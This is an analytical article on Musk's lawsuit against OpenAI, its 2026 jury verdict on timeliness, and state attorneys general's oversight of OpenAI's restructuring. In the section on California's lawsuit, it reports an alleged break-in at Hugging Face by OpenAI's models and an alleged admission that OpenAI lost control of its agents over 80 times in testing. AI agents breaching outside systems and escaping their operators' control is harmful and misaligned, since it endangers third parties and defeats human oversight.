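No gift agreement recorded either condition, so Musk relied mainly on emails. In September 2017 he told the other founders to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" or do something on their own, and Sam Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But Musk had also considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit business himself, and he proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla.

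OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any right to sue by donating through intermediaries. Much of the money came from donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor gives up ownership of the money for an immediate tax deduction but can still recommend which charities receive it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument because accepting it, she reasoned, would make many charitable gifts much harder to enforce.

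### The rulings before the trial

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024 and later asked the judge to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. She refused in March 2025 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). Musk had to show that he would probably win, and she considered it "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a trust. But she wrote that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit company causes "significant and irreparable harm", and she offered an early trial on that question.

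By January 2026 Musk had better evidence. Greg Brockman had written in private notes in November 2017 that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a benefit corporation three months later "then it was a lie". In 2018 Microsoft's Kevin Scott doubted that the big donors had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". In early 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

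Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a jury should decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched itself, and whether Microsoft had knowingly helped. She also let two fraud claims go ahead, but the verdict did not cover them. She deferred Musk's antitrust and false advertising claims, and OpenAI's counterclaims against him, to a later phase of the case.

The lawsuit also made OpenAI's return caps clearer. An OpenAI witness testified that the caps totaled more than $250 billion, which investors had to receive before the nonprofit shared in the remaining returns. Microsoft's cap was $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on the next and $60 billion on the third. These add up to $92 billion, so that figure was an actual cap and not only a return Microsoft hoped for. The January order applies the 20 percent annual increase only to the $60 billion. After four increases,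 Microsoft's total cap would therefore have been about $156 billion, not the $191 billion that results from applying the increase to the full $92 billion.

### The trial

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, according to Scripps News. Musk wanted an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure and $150 billion paid for charitable purposes rather than to himself, Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

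Musk told the jury that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". OpenAI's nonprofit still owned about a quarter of the business. But Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared the arrangement to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's side argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It said Musk knew this and sued because he could not control OpenAI and wanted to help his own company, xAI. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) summarizes both sides' arguments.

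On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They had deliberated for less than two hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft.

Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two years for unjust enrichment, counted from when he learned of the wrong or should have learned of it. Because he filed in August 2024, his trust claim was too late if he had good reason to know before August 2021. The record contained a good deal of earlier evidence:

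| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that he is being "swindled", by his own later testimony, and stops his quarterly donations |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for OpenAI LP |
| March 2019 | Altman sends him the draft announcement of the capped-profit company |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI "is essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| August 2021 | Cut-off for the trust claim |
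| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion, which Musk says revealed the wrong to him |
| August 2024 | Musk sues |

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how much it had changed. In March 2019 Altman told him that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman also told him how high the profit caps were, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

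A deadline for suing is fair to people who built or invested in a business while a critic stayed silent, but it works badly when a charity changes gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have pointed out that the nonprofit still controlled the business and would receive everything above the caps. By the time the loss was easier to prove, the early warnings were several years old.

### What the verdict left undecided

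No court has decided whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust, or even whether Musk's donations created one. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's (2026) report on the verdict form. Murray and Andhov conclude that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its rules. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* adds that the case did not settle whether a donor can rely on an informal understanding among founders in place of a gift agreement. Until a court settles that question, a donor who wants an AI laboratory to remain a nonprofit should put that condition in writing.

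Musk announced in May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of early December 2026, no decision on an appeal was publicly known. His chances look poor, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one. Even if he won, the most likely result would be a second trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had broken its promises.

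The verdict does not stop an attorney general from suing, since it concerned only what Musk knew and when. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the state could challenge OpenAI's 2019 transfer of assets until 2029. But OpenAI would surely answer that the state reviewed its structure in 2025 and agreed not to object.

### How the attorneys general avoided a trial

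Bonta and his Delaware colleague, Kathy Jennings, got OpenAI to change its 2025 restructuring plan without suing. In December 2024 Bonta's office asked for information about the planned transfer of assets and their value. In its letter, which The Markup (2025) obtained, the office cited OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose.

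OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, but California's charity law covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI disputed how far California law applied to it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected a similar argument in Musk's case because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and worked mainly there.

The two officials had leverage because a lawsuit would have delayed the restructuring even if OpenAI eventually won. OpenAI's investors had set deadlines for completing it, so the company had good reason to accept conditions. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes the process as a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations."

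### If OpenAI breaks its commitments

Attorney General Bonta's memorandum with OpenAI sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and sets no fines. If OpenAI stopped publishing its yearly report or withdrew the safety committee's right of approval, the attorney general would have to ask a judge to order the company to comply.

If the attorney general found that OpenAI had concealed something important in 2025, he could also argue that his promise not to object no longer held and challenge the deal itself. Under general charity law, he could ask a court to remove directors or make them repay the charity's losses. Jennings's statement of no objection likewise leaves Delaware free to sue the foundation's directors if they neglect their duties.

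A court would be reluctant to undo the recapitalization now, because Amazon and others have since bought billions of dollars' worth of shares, and many more people will own some after a listing. Giving the foundation additional shares or stronger control rights would be more practical.

Some breaches would also be much easier to prove than others. A judge could see from a corporate filing if the foundation had given up its Class N stock without notice. The state would need internal messages or a witness to show that directors put profit ahead of the mission in a safety decision.

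### California's lawsuit

In August 2026 Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued the foundation and the company.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. It attributes the attack to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI allegedly admitted to the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these allegations.

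Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to ordinary businesses, so he does not have to prove what OpenAI's charitable mission required. But a court could decide whether the tests endangered the public without deciding whether the foundation supervised the company properly. If the foundation had to pay penalties, some of the money would also come out of charitable assets.

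The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, asked Bonta in May to reexamine the 2025 deal in light of evidence from Musk's trial (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). Later that month it asked him to investigate whether OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras involved conflicts of interest and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). The investigation Bonta has announced concerns the security incidents, not the price or terms of the recapitalization.

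The securities regulator can make OpenAI tell investors how the foundation's control works and can penalize misleading statements, but it has no power to make a charity follow its mission. Full disclosure might even increase pressure on the foundation, since investors would see more clearly what its powers could cost them.

### Pressure to ease the terms before a listing

OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to ease their terms before it sells shares to the public. Investors would probably pay more for a company if no charity could halt its products. OpenAI and California can end their memorandum whenever both agree in writing, and it gives the public no say.

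To settle the November lawsuit, OpenAI could offer to pay a large sum and improve its security in exchange for terms that also loosened the foundation's control. There is no public sign that it has proposed this, and an attorney general who agreed would have to explain why he was relaxing supervision of a company he had just accused of endangering the public. But the people who negotiated the 2025 terms will eventually leave office. California could reduce the risk by promising to publish any proposed change and take public comments before agreeing to it.

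### How far to rely on public officials

An attorney general is in a much better position than a donor to enforce a charity's mission. The attorney general doesn't have to prove what conditions a donor attached to a gift ten years ago, has longer to act, and can demand records before suing.

A right to records doesn't guarantee access to them. A year after OpenAI promised him timely information, Bonta accused it of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A company with large legal resources can slow an investigation, and the state has limited staff to pursue it; the complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta.

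The attorneys general in both states are also elected politicians with other interests to consider. The 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General opens with several clauses about the jobs, tax revenue and more than $1 billion in yearly economic benefit that OpenAI brings to California. The company also promised to keep its headquarters there. This may be good for the state, but it does little to make AGI benefit humanity, and an official who values it has a reason not to enforce the constraints too strictly.

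OpenAI and its critics both try to influence these officials. Three weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked Bonta and Jennings to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). EyesOnOpenAI pressed Bonta to act against OpenAI.

Officials have good reasons to settle as well. If Bonta had sued in 2025, he might have lost, and OpenAI could then have gone ahead without any of his conditions. A long case might also have reduced the value of the charity's stake. But because he settled, no judge examined whether the foundation received enough, and critics who thought it didn't had no ruling to appeal.

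Musk's case partly made up for this by putting Brockman's notes, Microsoft's emails and the caps on investors' returns on the public record. But Musk, who paid for it, is one of the richest people in the world and owned a competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI lost. Few donors could afford such a case, and a judge or jury will always have a reason to doubt a plaintiff who is also a rival.

### OpenAI's defense of the outcome

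OpenAI argues that the restructuring preserved the charity and made it wealthy. When Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, the company called its foundation "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. In 2025 it had told Bonta that it had met all its legal obligations and had not breached any charitable trust.

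The foundation still appoints the company's board. At the end of 2025, its OpenAI shares and rights to shares were worth nearly 1,300 times what donors had given while OpenAI was a pure nonprofit. This is a strong argument against the remedy Musk wanted, because dismantling the for-profit business could have destroyed most of the charity's wealth.

The foundation's wealth is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI departed from its purpose. A charity's directors cannot excuse a breach of trust by showing that it was profitable, and the fair comparison is with what the nonprofit gave up rather than what donors paid in. Nor does the wealth show that the foundation uses its control. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment published a year after the deal, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

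No charity controls Anthropic, so an attorney general has no comparable charitable assets to protect. The company and some long-term stockholders can enforce the terms of its trust, but they are also the most likely to profit if the trustees do nothing. California could still sue Anthropic under the laws it used against OpenAI in November, but only if the company had deceived or endangered the public.
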